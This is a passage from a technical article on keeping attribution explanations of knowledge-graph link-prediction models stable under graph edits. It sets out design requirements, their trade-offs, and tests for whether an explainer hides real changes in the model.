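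A probabilistic guarantee can also cover the explanation itself. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* proposes measuring how fast an explanation changes between an input and sampled neighbours, then calculating an upper limit on that rate that should hold with a chosen probability. On a knowledge graph, the neighbours could be past revisions, but the limit would then be reliable only while new updates resembled old ones.

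### Requirements for an explainable model on a knowledge graph

None of these methods guarantees that explanations of link prediction stay stable when labelled triples are edited. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists certified limits on how much attributions can change as an open problem. Model builders can still prevent the main failures described in earlier sections, though each remedy has a drawback.

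**The model should depend smoothly on the graph.** No single triple should switch it to entirely different reasoning, as happens when a tenth known drug puts a protein under a different rule. Limiting how far a score can move also limits how far its Shapley values can move. Developers can make the model smoother by replacing sharp thresholds with gradual ones, or by averaging its scores over copies of the graph with some triples missing. This reduces accuracy, particularly for predictions that need a chain of facts. Sharp responses are also sometimes correct. For example, if a regulator withdraws Drug A because it damages the liver, the one new triple recording this should change the recommendation.

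**An explainer should treat equivalent encodings of a fact the same way.** Otherwise, adding the inverse of a known triple can make the original seem unimportant. The simplest solution is to convert inverse relations, redirected identifiers and duplicate entities to a single form before either the model or the explainer processes them. This requires maintaining a list of equivalences, and mistakes in the list do harm. For example, merging *drives* with *associated with* would make explanations more stable by erasing a difference that biologists care about. Averaging over all equivalent versions of a graph avoids choosing a single form, but ten facts with two forms each already produce 1,024 versions.

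**Explanations should be reported with their uncertainty.** A user who sees only one run may attribute a change in the explanation to new evidence when it came from a new random seed. Credible intervals account for the explainer's sampling noise, and repeated training runs show how much the explanation depends on the model's seed. Running the explainer five times on each of five trained models would require 25 explanations per prediction, plus the extra training.

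**Explainers should show users the alternatives when more than one route supports a prediction.** An explainer that must choose between two equally good routes can switch between them after an irrelevant edit, or with no edit at all. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for ordinary data. When features carry overlapping information, no method that ranks them all from a single trained model can be both faithful to that model and stable under retraining. The most important feature changed under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over many models gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores, so they are effectively tied. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* shows that even a faithful method can't rank features stably when the differences in their true importance are small compared with the noise.

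Finding and reading the alternatives takes time. With five routes of two triples each, there are 32 smallest sets of deletions that would break all five. Listing the routes gives the same information in a form a person can use, but an explainer must first work out which triples form each route.

A more general objection is that enforced stability can hide real changes in the model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* acknowledges that its stability score can reach its maximum for attributions that have nothing to do with the model. A formal guarantee has the same weakness. In the earlier Protein Q example, one added triple was a good reason to replace the whole explanation. An explainer guaranteed to keep both old triples after any single edit could not report that change.

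The objection is strongest against methods that stabilise the explanation without changing the model, for example by penalising an explainer whenever its output changes. If the model itself responds less to single triples, a more stable explanation can be accurate, although the model may then miss facts that matter. Developers can check for the problem by testing one set of edits that should leave the model's reasons unchanged, such as restating facts or correcting identifiers, and another that should change them, such as deleting the strongest route or adding a stronger one. Removal tests on the edited graph can confirm that the second set changed what the model relies on. An explainer that simply resists change will do well on the first set but badly on the second.
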